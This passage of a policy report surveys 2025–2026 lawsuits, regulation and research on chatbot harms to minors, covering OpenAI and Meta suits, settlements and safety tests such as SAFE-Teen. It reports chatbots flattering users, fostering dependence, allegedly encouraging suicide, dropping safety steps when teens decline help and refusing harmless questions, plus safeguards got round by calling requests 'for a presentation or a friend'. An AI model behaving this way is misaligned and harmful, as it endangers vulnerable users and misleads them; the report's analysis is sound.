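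Some suits concern people who never used the chatbot. Families of people killed or injured in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed seven federal suits in April 2026. According to Michigan Public (2026), they claim that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for planning gun violence and failed to tell the authorities. These cases raise the question of whether a company that detects danger must warn someone. The same question arises when a teenager is in danger and the company could warn a parent.

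### The October 2026 suits

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts 13 new complaints on October 13 and 14, eight from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs.

The most serious of the private suits concerns the suicide of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His family's lawyers, Tech Justice Law (2026), say he had no history of mental illness and that ChatGPT, unprompted, drew him into philosophical conversations over three months that convinced him life was suffering. His father told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) that the words "eudaimonia", a Greek term for living well, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) lists the case among the 33 in the coordinated proceeding.

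In the Habib case, unlike the Raines', the family reports no earlier illness, so OpenAI cannot as easily point to existing risk factors. The lawyers also say that police found no family or emotional cause for his death. But failing to find another cause does not establish that ChatGPT was the cause, and teenagers can hide distress from their families, as Adam did. The conversations with ChatGPT will matter more. A discussion of whether life is suffering can be ordinary philosophy, and a rule that kept teenagers from having it would also block much schoolwork.

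Two other plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that ChatGPT caused them to develop psychosis, from which they are recovering. Their lawyers do not give their ages. James Gates filed the fourth suit in the San Francisco court. The fifth, a proposed class action in federal court on behalf of a mother and her two children, concerns how OpenAI obtained children's data. Because it makes a privacy claim, even a complete victory might do little to change what chatbots tell children.

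### OpenAI's safeguards for teenagers

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI publicly admitted that safety training can degrade in long conversations, and gave an example that closely resembles what the family alleges. The company also said it had made progress in reducing sycophancy and emotional reliance with GPT-5, released that month, according to Fortune (2025). Over the following months it added four protections intended wholly or partly for minors.

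OpenAI launched parental controls in September 2025, which take effect when a parent and a teenager agree to link their accounts. The teenager's account then gets stricter limits on graphic material and on sexual, romantic or violent role-play. The parent can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and can turn off memory, voice mode or image generation, but cannot read the conversations. A teenager can undo the link, although OpenAI then notifies the parent. Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at the Washington Post, reported in October 2025 that he got around the controls within minutes by logging out and opening a new account. Parents who think their child uses ChatGPT only for homework, as the Raines might well have thought in 2024, also have little reason to set up the link.

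Alerts to parents depend on the same link. If OpenAI's software detects possible signs of self-harm in a teenager's conversation, trained staff review it. If they see acute distress, the company contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out. Human review should reduce false alarms, but it takes time, and an alert could put a teenager at risk if the parent is contributing to the distress. Detection is the harder part. A system that scored each message separately might have missed Adam's last image, but tracking the weekly count would have given OpenAI reason to alert his parents months earlier.

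Age prediction, which OpenAI began introducing in January 2026, is meant for teenagers whose accounts are not linked to a parent's. A model estimates whether a user is under 18 from the age they give, how long the account has existed, the times of day they are active and how they use ChatGPT. If the user is probably under 18, or the system is unsure, the account automatically gets the teenage restrictions. An adult who is wrongly restricted can verify their age, for example with a selfie, but a minor mistaken for an adult gets the adult version and has no reason to report the error. Even when the system correctly identifies a minor, parents get alerts only if the accounts are linked. ChatGPT's memory had allegedly recorded that Adam was 16. If so, the main problem in his case was that the recorded age did not change how ChatGPT treated him, and better prediction would not have fixed that.

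Crisis routing also applies to adults. When the software detects acute distress, it can pass the conversation to a model that spends longer working out its reply, which OpenAI expects to follow safety rules more consistently. The reply may also direct the user to a crisis line. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* quotes an April 2026 statement in which the company said it had continued training ChatGPT to recognize distress, de-escalate and "guide people toward real-world support". In May it announced the changes for risk that builds up gradually. Routing can still fail if the user never sounds distressed. Mathias Habib's conversations, as his lawyers describe them, were about how to live well, and it is not obvious which message should have triggered a different response.

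The protections could plausibly help, and the first two partly meet what the Raines asked for. But OpenAI chose the triggers and can change them, and its claims about reliability in long conversations come from its own testing. In their October suits, the state attorneys general argue that some of OpenAI's guardrails are easy to get around and that the company misled parents about how safe ChatGPT was.

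## Meta's chatbots and the state lawsuits that followed the social media cases

Meta offers a general assistant, Meta AI, and AI characters inside Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, so a teenager can use a chatbot and a social network in the same app. States sued Meta over its social networks in 2023, and nine states brought similar claims against OpenAI in 2026. These suits are based mostly on consumer protection statutes, which forbid deceptive or unfair business practices regardless of the product.

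### Meta's rules for its chatbots

In August 2025 Reuters revealed an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Staff and contractors used it to decide which chatbot replies were acceptable when they built and trained the products. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carries the Reuters report, quotes a rule that let chatbots "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". The document banned describing a child as sexually desirable, but the ban mentioned only children under 13. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document, which noted that acceptable replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable".

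Meta confirmed the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages about children "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said the company had removed them after Reuters asked about them. He also acknowledged that Meta had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently. Meta declined to release the revised document, so outsiders cannot check what replaced the deleted passages.

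Senator Josh Hawley demanded Meta's records within days. In a separate letter, Senator Markey's office pointed out that the document repeatedly used examples of chatbots talking to children, even though Meta purportedly keeps children off its platforms. One example involved an eight-year-old. These examples could matter under COPPA, which bases a general service's duties on what the company actually knows. But an invented child in a training document is much weaker proof of that knowledge than a record of a real child's account.

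The document could also help either side in a case like Garcia's. Judge Conway had doubted that any person chose the words of Character.AI's chatbots. Written rules on acceptable replies are better evidence of human choice, which would strengthen a company's free speech defense. But they are also good evidence that the company foresaw the conversations and decided to allow them.

Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, told Reuters that letting a user post troubling material differs from producing it. She thought the legal consequences of that difference were unsettled, but that "morally, ethically and technically, it's clearly a different question." The document illustrates her point, since Meta's staff were deciding what the company's own product could say to a child.

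In January 2026 Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters "until the updated experience is ready". According to an Associated Press report carried by Fine Day Radio, the suspension applied to users who gave a minor's birthdate and to those Meta's age prediction software flagged as suspected minors. They could still use the Meta AI assistant. The change probably removed only part of the risk, because the same guidelines had governed the characters and the assistant, and Adam Raine's case suggests that a teenager can confide in an assistant too. Meta made the announcement a week before it was due to stand trial in Los Angeles over its social media apps.

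### The verdicts and the August settlement

Two juries ruled against Meta in March 2026. In New Mexico, jurors found that the company had violated the state's consumer protection law and imposed $375 million in penalties. In Los Angeles, jurors found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in a suit by a young woman who said their apps had addicted her as a child, and awarded her $6 million in total. The Los Angeles case was a personal injury suit, so it is more relevant to private claims such as the Raines' than to the states' cases.

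The largest case went to trial in Oakland, California, on August 18, with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey as the first plaintiffs. It ended eight days later in a settlement with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), the states' main accusations were that Meta used features that encouraged excessive use, misled the public about the risks, and collected data from children under 13 in violation of COPPA. Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

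Meta must pay $12.19 billion over ten years, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026). The total rises to $17.1 billion only if rival platforms accept similar safety terms and payments. Texas made a separate deal worth more than $1 billion, which brings the maximum to the widely reported $18 billion. The guaranteed $12.19 billion is about 6% of the roughly $200 billion in penalties that the four states at trial were seeking, according to AEI.

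The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) sets out the main changes for users under 18:

- a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift and which falls to one hour if rivals agree to similar terms
- a default block from midnight to 6 a.m., which would grow to 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. on the same condition
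- no notifications at night or during the school day
- no display of like counts and no cosmetic surgery filters
- the option of a feed that does not use personal data to choose posts
- a reply within six hours to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content

Within a year, Meta must also be able to distinguish between children under 13, teenagers and adults with a specified level of accuracy. An independent auditor will have access to its staff, systems and internal data. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes Jeff Allen of the nonprofit Integrity Institute, who welcomed the auditor but expected that the states would have to keep the reports confidential. If so, parents would have little more evidence than before about whether the changes work. *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Jennifer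 King of Stanford noted that the agreement does not restrict infinite scroll, and that New Mexico's attorney general complained that it omits protections his state had won at trial.

None of the changes that California lists concerns chatbots, although two years of negotiation over Meta's harm to minors produced detailed rules for like counts. The time limits may reduce how long a teenager talks to a chatbot inside Instagram or Facebook, but they don't affect the chatbot's replies or cover WhatsApp. The states filed their complaint in October 2023, before most of the public concern about chatbots, which probably explains the omission.

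Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, found no precedent for the payments that depend on rivals, in which a company pays state officials a bounty to impose rules on its competitors. TikTok made a similar deal with Alabama a month later, paying $116.2 million at once and promising another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle. Meta (2026) argued that the protections will be "truly effective" only if TikTok and YouTube adopt them too. That argument is fair because teenagers can switch apps, but it also serves Meta's interest in not being the only company with a time limit.

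### How the states turned to OpenAI

In December 2025, a coalition of 42 states warned OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google and xAI to protect vulnerable chatbot users. The next month, Kentucky sued Character.AI under its consumer protection law while preparing for trial against Meta. On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Later in June, the coalition subpoenaed OpenAI, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*.

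Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on October 14. All eight had joined the Meta settlement seven weeks earlier. They share lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the complaints, but each state filed in its own courts. Counting Florida's case, nine state courts could answer much the same questions differently.

Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that 42 attorneys general joined the 2023 litigation against Meta and that Arizona's is the only Democrat among the eight suing OpenAI. This comparison may overstate the partisan divide, since 42 states joined the June investigation of OpenAI and some may still be gathering evidence.

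The table compares the claims in the nine suits with those against Meta.

| Claim against OpenAI | Counterpart in the Meta cases |
|---|---|
| OpenAI misled parents and other users about safety | Meta misled families and the public about the risks of its apps |
| Flattery and simulated emotion keep users talking and make them dependent | Features such as notifications and feeds drive compulsive use |
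| OpenAI collects children's data without proper consent | Meta collected data from children under 13 |
| ChatGPT encourages suicide, violence and delusions in its own replies | No close counterpart: users write most of the posts on a social network |
| OpenAI advertises ChatGPT as reliable, but it gives bad medical and tax advice | None |
| AI agents may commit computer crimes or act against the user's wishes | None |

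### Misleading claims about safety

The October suits mainly allege deception. This is the easiest claim to carry over from the cases against Meta because the legal test is the same for a social network and a chatbot. A state has to identify what the company told the public and show that it was misleading.

The nine states cite many kinds of statements. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI assured parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers, and that its advertisements showed the chatbot helping to run a farm and manage users' health but didn't disclose that it makes mistakes. The October complaints also cite OpenAI's former nonprofit status, the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it gave its app, and its pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. Florida alleges that the company promised 20% and delivered 1% to 2%.

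Some of these statements are more useful to the states than others. The computing pledge is specific enough to check, but few parents would have chosen a chatbot for their child because of it. An age rating bears much more directly on that choice. Broad statements, such as that safety is "core to our mission", may count as puffery, the legal term for praise too vague for a customer to rely on. On reliability, OpenAI can also point out that ChatGPT displays a notice that it can make mistakes.

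A deception claim could also succeed without making ChatGPT safer for children. Meta's settlement forbids the company from making false statements about its safety features, and a court could order the same of OpenAI. OpenAI could then comply by promising less, without changing ChatGPT's replies.

### Engagement and dependency

The states accuse OpenAI of using sycophancy and imitation of human feeling to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. Bernard and Hendrix call this "highly reminiscent" of the claims against social media companies. Florida, whose complaint is the most detailed, objects that ChatGPT refers to itself as "I", imitates sympathy and ends replies by suggesting further topics. It alleges that longer conversations give OpenAI more training data and help it sell more expensive subscriptions.

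Florida's best example is Allan Brooks, one of the private plaintiffs, who came to believe he had made a mathematical breakthrough. According to the complaint, ChatGPT told him he would need a paid subscription to develop his theory, and he bought one immediately. A former OpenAI safety researcher later found that ChatGPT had agreed with him in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. His case shows how flattery might lead to a sale, but it is little evidence about minors because Brooks is an adult. Florida also cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT answered "yes" about ten times as often as "no". This is weak evidence of manipulation, because "yes" is the right answer to many questions and people may mostly ask for things ChatGPT can do.

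Intent is harder to prove. Engineers choose to add a notification or an endless feed, but sycophancy can emerge from training without anyone intending it. Florida calls it a feature designed to keep users "hooked". OpenAI has acknowledged that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous", but admitting this defect doesn't show that the company planned it. OpenAI's motive is also less obvious than Meta's, since a subscriber on a flat monthly fee who chats more uses more computing power without paying more. Internal documents could settle the matter, as could evidence that OpenAI kept a flattering model because people used it more.

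Some remedies in the Meta settlement would also work for a chatbot. OpenAI could set a daily time limit or close the app at night. A two-hour cap would have limited Adam Raine's long daily use, but it would not have changed what ChatGPT told him in those two hours. Chatbots have no like counts to hide, and no term of the settlement would make a model less inclined to agree with users.

### Children's data

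The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent and failing to check whether users are children. Florida estimates that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the state wants a court to stop OpenAI from collecting certain data from these children without parental consent.

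The multistate case against Meta relied directly on COPPA in federal court. Florida's suit includes a count based on COPPA violations, according to PPC Land, but brings it under state consumer law and expressly disclaims any federal claim, which should help keep the case in a Florida court. Montana also relies on a state privacy law.

The data may also be more sensitive. A social network can infer from what a child watches that she is unhappy, whereas a chatbot may have her own account of why. Florida alleges that OpenAI also uses conversations by default to improve its models. The states would still have to show what OpenAI knew, at least where they rely on COPPA's standard. The age prediction that OpenAI introduced in 2026 may help them because it gives the company more information about its users, although it predicts whether they are under 18, not under 13.

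### Claims with no counterpart

The most serious new claims concern ChatGPT's own replies. Florida's complaint describes killings and suicides by people who had used the chatbot and quotes what it wrote to several of them. States suing a social network usually focus on its features, partly because of Section 230, while the states suing OpenAI can quote the product directly. That makes their claims easier to understand, but it also invites a free speech defense, and in each case OpenAI can dispute whether the reply caused the harm.

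Other claims have little to do with minors. The October suits raise the danger of autonomous agents, citing OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Iowa has a separate count on how OpenAI tests such agents. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some states also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values. A consumer protection court would be poorly suited to settling that question. These demands could also distract from the narrower claims about children, which have a record of success.

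### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI responded to the October suits by citing its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users, which it said "many other AI products lack". It had already combined several of these in ChatGPT for Teens, a version of the chatbot, in August 2026. It conceded that "no system can be perfect" and said it wanted to work with states on policies "that apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company."

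The safeguards are relevant to what a court should order now, but they are a weaker defense against claims about earlier years because OpenAI introduced most of them after Adam Raine's death. The objection to being singled out is stronger, since a judgment against OpenAI would not bind Google or xAI.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices that closely resembles the state laws. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about companion chatbots. It asked how they make money from engagement, approve characters, test for harm to children, enforce age limits and use what people tell the chatbots. The orders were for a study and did not accuse the companies of breaking the law. Five of the seven recipients run social media services or share an owner with one, so the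 agency was already using one legal power to examine both industries.

The FTC began a separate investigation in the summer of 2026. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported in October that the agency had confirmed the subpoenas and was looking into possible consumer protection violations. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The investigation seems to cover more than harm to minors, and the subpoenas don't establish that either company broke the law.

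### How far consumer law reaches

Under the FTC's statute, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The test does not require a false statement, so it can cover a harmful design that the company describes honestly. Florida's law defines unfairness differently, but the state's complaint closely follows the federal wording, alleging that ChatGPT's dangers are substantial, outweigh its benefits and are hard for the public to avoid.

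The test can apply to either product but may give different results. It is hard to name a large benefit that teenagers would lose if Instagram hid its like counts. ChatGPT helps many of them with schoolwork, so a state that challenges the whole product, as Florida sometimes does, will find it difficult to show that the harms outweigh the benefits. Showing this is much easier when a state challenges one practice, such as continuing to discuss suicide methods with a child. Parental controls complicate the question of whether families could reasonably avoid the harm. OpenAI can argue that the controls let families prevent it, and the states can reply that many parents don't know about the danger.

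The Meta cases are good evidence that consumer law can produce payments and detailed design changes without a new statute, but weaker evidence of what a judge could impose on a company that refused to settle. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, reports that some observers doubt the terms would survive constitutional scrutiny if a law or court order had required them. A restriction on what a chatbot may write would probably face a stronger constitutional objection than a limit on night-time notifications. By early December 2026, there were no reports of a ruling on the merits in any of the nine suits against OpenAI.

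Consumer law is also slow and proceeds one company at a time. Almost three years passed between the states' complaint against Meta and the settlement, and the states still needed a $5 billion incentive to try to extend the terms to Meta's rivals. A statute could set the same rules for every company before the next product appears, if its definitions cover that product.

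## What surveys, tests and clinical studies show

The lawsuits concern a few dozen people whose families or states sued because something had gone badly wrong. Anyone writing rules for all chatbots also needs to know how many minors use them, how often the replies are unsafe, and whether users end up better or worse off. Surveys now measure use fairly well, and tests with simulated teenagers have found frequent failures. But no published study had followed young chatbot users over time to see whether their risk of suicide rose or fell, according to *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026), an August review by researchers at the crisis service Crisis Text Line.

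### How many minors use chatbots, and for what

When the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025, 64% said they used chatbots. More than one in four did so daily, according to Scientific American's *Teen AI Chatbot Use Surges, Raising Mental Health Concerns*. Most of this use was practical. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 57% had looked for information and 54% had got help with schoolwork, while 16% had had casual conversations and 12% had sought emotional support or advice. Only about half of parents said their teenager used a chatbot, so some evidently didn't know.

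The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, but many users are younger. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for families and campaigns for stricter rules, surveyed 1,204 children in March 2026. Its *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) puts chatbot use at 58% among those aged 9 to 12, 71% at ages 13 to 15 and 77% at 16 and 17. A second survey from the same organization, Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), published in October, reports a lower figure of nearly half for the youngest group. Different wording or sampling error could explain the gap. Both figures suggest that a stated minimum age keeps few children out.

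Personal use is harder to count. *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (Common Sense Media, 2025) gave the most widely quoted figure, 72%. The survey also counted tools such as ChatGPT as companions, according to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025). The group's own researcher wondered whether some teenagers had confused such tools with companions, though he still thought that many used companions (Education Week, 2025). The best data on mental health come from a RAND-led study, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), which asked whether young people had ever sought a chatbot's advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed.

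| Survey | Sample | Personal use |
|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, April–May 2025 | 1,060 aged 13–17 | 72% had used an "AI companion" |
| Pew, September–October 2025 | 1,458 aged 13–17 | 12% had sought emotional support or advice |
| RAND-led team, November 2025 | 1,009 aged 12–21 | 19% had sought mental health advice |
| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | 1,204 aged 9–17 | About 32% had discussed feelings or personal problems |

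The last figure is 37% of the 86% who used any AI. These results don't contradict one another, because a child can ask a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend without thinking of it as mental health advice. Headlines can further obscure the difference by combining uses. *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support* (Chatterjee, 2026) gives a single figure for both, reporting that four in five teenagers use chatbots for these purposes.

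The RAND-led figure also includes young adults. Among those aged 18 to 21, 24% had asked for such advice. The survey's population weights imply about 16% for ages 12 to 17, or roughly four million minors. The overall share was 13.1% in the team's previous survey, so use is growing quickly, but the exact pace is uncertain because the wording changed slightly and the earlier survey's date is unclear. The team dates it to 2024, but Psychiatric News' *More than one in eight U.S. youth use AI chatbots* dates it to February and March 2025.

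Of the young people who had sought this advice, 63% had told nobody and only 16% had told a trusted adult. A parent who relies on a child to mention a problem may hear nothing. About 92% called the advice at least somewhat helpful but only 25% called it very helpful, and McBain and colleagues caution that the 92% figure may reflect flattery. In Common Sense Media's March survey, 17% of young chatbot users said a chatbot had shown or told them something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for their age, and a third of those told a trusted adult about it.

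Few children would talk to a chatbot first about their feelings. In the March survey, 56% chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot. Among those who often felt lonely, 14% chose a chatbot. Average use may therefore be a poor measure of risk, since the children who rely on chatbots most tend to have fewer people to turn to.

### Tests in which researchers posed as teenagers

Surveys cannot show what chatbots reply, so several groups have posed as teenagers and recorded the answers. The best-known example is *Fake Friend* (2025), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns against harmful content online. Its researchers opened ChatGPT accounts for three invented 13-year-olds and used a fixed list of prompts for each, on mental health, eating disorders or substance abuse. They then repeated the prompts on a larger scale and classed 638 of 1,200 responses (53%) as harmful.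 Education Week (2025) reports that 47% of the harmful responses led to a follow-up from the chatbot that encouraged further harmful behavior.

The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations and reported in *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (PBS, 2025) that ChatGPT typically gave a warning and then provided detailed, personalized plans. When it refused, the researchers could often get an answer by saying that the request was for a presentation or a friend. The test is good evidence that the safeguards were easy to get around, but it doesn't measure how often real teenagers get harmful answers, because the researchers chose prompts that invited such answers. The test also covered an old version of ChatGPT. The group published its results on August 6, 2025, just before OpenAI released GPT-5, and OpenAI has since moved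 to the GPT-6 family.

In its 2025 assessments, Common Sense Media worked with Stanford researchers to imitate the way teenagers talk about suicide, using casual, indirect language and hints spread over several messages. According to a summary by Zuromski and colleagues, general assistants had become much better at answering explicit statements and usually offered crisis resources, but they still missed hints scattered through a conversation. Companion chatbots struggled even with explicit statements. Common Sense Media rated chatbots such as ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for teenagers who want mental health support.

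Two smaller studies in medical journals also found problems with companions. Clark (2025), in *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, presented three fictional teenagers to ten therapy and companion chatbots. When one of them, a girl, used a euphemism for suicide, three of the ten chatbots supported her wish. Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, examined 25 chatbots. All ten general assistants had a content policy on self-harm, compared with seven of the fifteen companions, and only nine of the 25 had any age verification. Companies change their chatbots often, so the difference between general assistants and companions is more likely to have lasted than the exact numbers.

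### What current models do

The largest test of 2026 models is *SAFE-Teen*, from Stanford University and the evaluation company Vals AI. Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 32,555 simulated conversations with 18 chatbot configurations, including models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Muse Spark families.

Twelve clinicians helped design the test and supplied 106 scenarios, each with a fictional teenager aged 13 to 17, an opening message and facts that the teenager might reveal later. A language model then played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges, adapting each message to the chatbot's last reply. The software copied the conversation at certain points, such as when the chatbot offered outside help. The teenager accepted the offer in one copy and declined it in the other, so researchers could compare how the chatbot handled each response. A second language model graded the chatbot's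 replies against 22 safety criteria.

Each scenario ran once without added instructions and once with a prompt that gave the user's age range. The prompt also told the chatbot to put safety first, avoid romance and emotional dependence, and encourage the teenager to seek support from trusted people.

| Criterion | Failure rate without the teen prompt | Failure rate with it |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
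| Encouraging emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Romantic or sexual relationship | 26% | 5% |
| Helping with dangerous substance use | 56% | 22% |
| Missing indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Inadequate response to recent self-harm | About 75% | About 75% |

The prompt made every model safer overall but barely improved results on the suicide and self-harm criteria in the table. This matters for laws that rely on age assurance, because once a chatbot has identified a user as 15, an instruction can apparently stop most romantic role-play, but it does not make the model better at detecting that a sad but unspecific message may be about suicide. Even if ChatGPT had acted on the age it allegedly recorded for Adam Raine, it might still have failed to detect some of the warning signs.

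Failure rates also varied widely between models. Without the teen prompt, they ranged from 14% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to 62% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. With the prompt, the lowest rate was 7.5%, from Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at a high setting that lets the model reason at length before it answers. On acute harm, the same model failed 11% of the criteria at that setting and 20% at its lowest reasoning setting. Longer reasoning costs more to run, so a company might not offer it in a free version, which most teenagers probably use. Companies with broadly similar technology got very different results, which undercuts any claim that unsafe replies are unavoidable.

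Chatbots failed more often in several ways when the teenager pushed back. When the teenager kept pressing after a refusal, chatbots without the prompt became about 12 percentage points more likely to offer a mental health diagnosis or help with substance misuse. When the teenager declined outside help, the rate of failures on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points without the prompt and 1.6 with it.

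Mock and colleagues looked for the cause of the failures in the reasoning that nine of the chatbots save before replying. When the reasoning did not include the risk, 66% of the replies failed. When it included the risk but not a plan for every required step, 58% still failed. When it included a full plan, 14% failed. Better detection alone would therefore fix only part of the problem. Chatbots that deliberately skipped a step almost always did so because the teenager had refused help. Such politeness is usually good in an assistant, but a clinician would be expected to raise the subject again.

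A chatbot failed a criterion if it failed in any version of a scenario, so the headline rate of 43.3% is not the share of conversations that went wrong. In the comparison of teenagers who accepted or declined help, failure rates were about 20% and 24% without the prompt. The researchers also tested models through developer interfaces, without the parental alerts and other protections in consumer apps, and had to approximate the instructions that companies use for teenagers, so real products may do better. They may also do worse over months of use with memory turned on, which 20 exchanges cannot reproduce.

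The grader, Claude Sonnet 5.5, is another weak point. It was also one of the models tested, though it did not give itself the best score. It matched the clinicians' majority view on 91% of the judgments that had one, but most of those judgments were about whether a criterion applied at all. The clinicians often disagreed with each other, for instance about when a question about suicide is helpful and when it introduces a new worry. Anyone basing a legal standard on such tests would first have to settle some of those disagreements.

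More caution is not always safer, either. Zuromski and colleagues cite a study in which only 4% of replies to suicide-related questions contained evidence-based prevention content, and others in which chatbots refused harmless questions about suicide. Schleider and Morris (2026), in *Debate*, argue that refusal and crisis referral may protect developers while failing to meet a teenager's immediate needs. They want general chatbots to connect teenagers with proven forms of help. Their doubts about referral have some support. In one set of interviews with adults who had used chatbots in a crisis, none reported contacting a crisis line the chatbot had suggested. Nobody has measured whether teenagers do. OpenAI's point that ChatGPT referred Adam Raine to help more than 100 times is therefore weaker than it sounds.

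### OpenAI's estimate of suicidal conversations

Only the companies can see real conversations on a large scale. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025) described changes made with more than 170 mental health experts, which the company said had cut undesirable responses by 65% to 80%. OpenAI also estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users, or about 1.2 million of some 800 million people, had conversations with signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It estimated that 0.15% showed signs of emotional dependence and 0.07% showed signs of psychosis or mania. According to The Decoder, OpenAI warned that the figures are rough and the groups overlap.

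The estimate shows that a general assistant regularly talks to people in danger, so its maker can hardly treat such conversations as unexpected. It doesn't measure whether ChatGPT made those people better or worse, and it includes no separate figure for minors. Many teenagers are suicidal for reasons unconnected with AI. A federal survey cited by McBain and colleagues found that 20% of high school students had considered attempting suicide in 2023. Any chatbot with millions of teenage users will talk to many such students, whatever effect it has on them.

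The figure could also be too low, because it depends on what OpenAI's software can recognize. If that software has trouble recognizing hints, as chatbots do in tests, it will miss some of the teenagers at risk. The figure is also weekly, so it doesn't measure how many different people are affected over a year.

The share of chatbot conversations that count as mental health conversations can depend heavily on the researcher's definition. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, analyzed 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations from users in general. The share was 0.21% when they counted only conversations in which a real person asked for help with a psychological problem, and 4.9%, or 23 times as high, when they counted any conversation that touched on mental health. If a law required companies to report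 "mental health conversations" without defining the term, the companies' figures would therefore not be comparable.

### Loneliness, dependence and mood

Most studies of AI use and minors' well-being are surveys taken at one point in time. In Common Sense Media's March survey, 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. Daily users rated their happiness at 7.9 out of 10 on average, while children who never used AI rated theirs at 8.5. Among daily users, 42% said a month without AI would be hard, and 19% sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people do.

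Common Sense Media warns that these results cannot show cause and effect. AI use may make children lonelier, lonely children may seek out AI, or something else, such as trouble at school, may lead to both. Age could also matter, since older teenagers use AI more and may be less happy for other reasons. The survey offers some support for the idea that lonely children seek out AI. Nearly half of the children who found it hard to make friends had discussed their feelings with AI, compared with 31% of those who found it easy. But using a chatbot could still make a lonely child lonelier.

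Trials can separate these explanations because they assign people to use a chatbot or not. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a 2025 review that pooled studies of adolescents and young adults, found that chatbots reduced distress and encouraged healthy behavior overall. The most consistent results came from chatbots that choose from prewritten replies. Results for generative chatbots, the kind most teenagers use, were promising but varied more.

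The main trials of generative chatbots involved adults. In a 2025 trial at Dartmouth College, 210 adults with mental health problems, or at risk of them, either got access to Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, or went on a waiting list. Symptoms of depression fell more in the group with access, but staff monitored the conversations, and a teenager using ChatGPT at night has no such supervision. The same year, researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had 981 adults use ChatGPT for four weeks. The heaviest users ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, but the researchers had not randomly assigned how much people used it, so here too it is unclear which caused which.

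Chatbots may also help some people through a crisis. Zuromski and colleagues cite a survey of adult students who used an AI companion, 3% of whom said it had kept them from attempting suicide. Like reports of harm, these are credible accounts of how a chatbot could affect someone, but nobody can check what would have happened without it.

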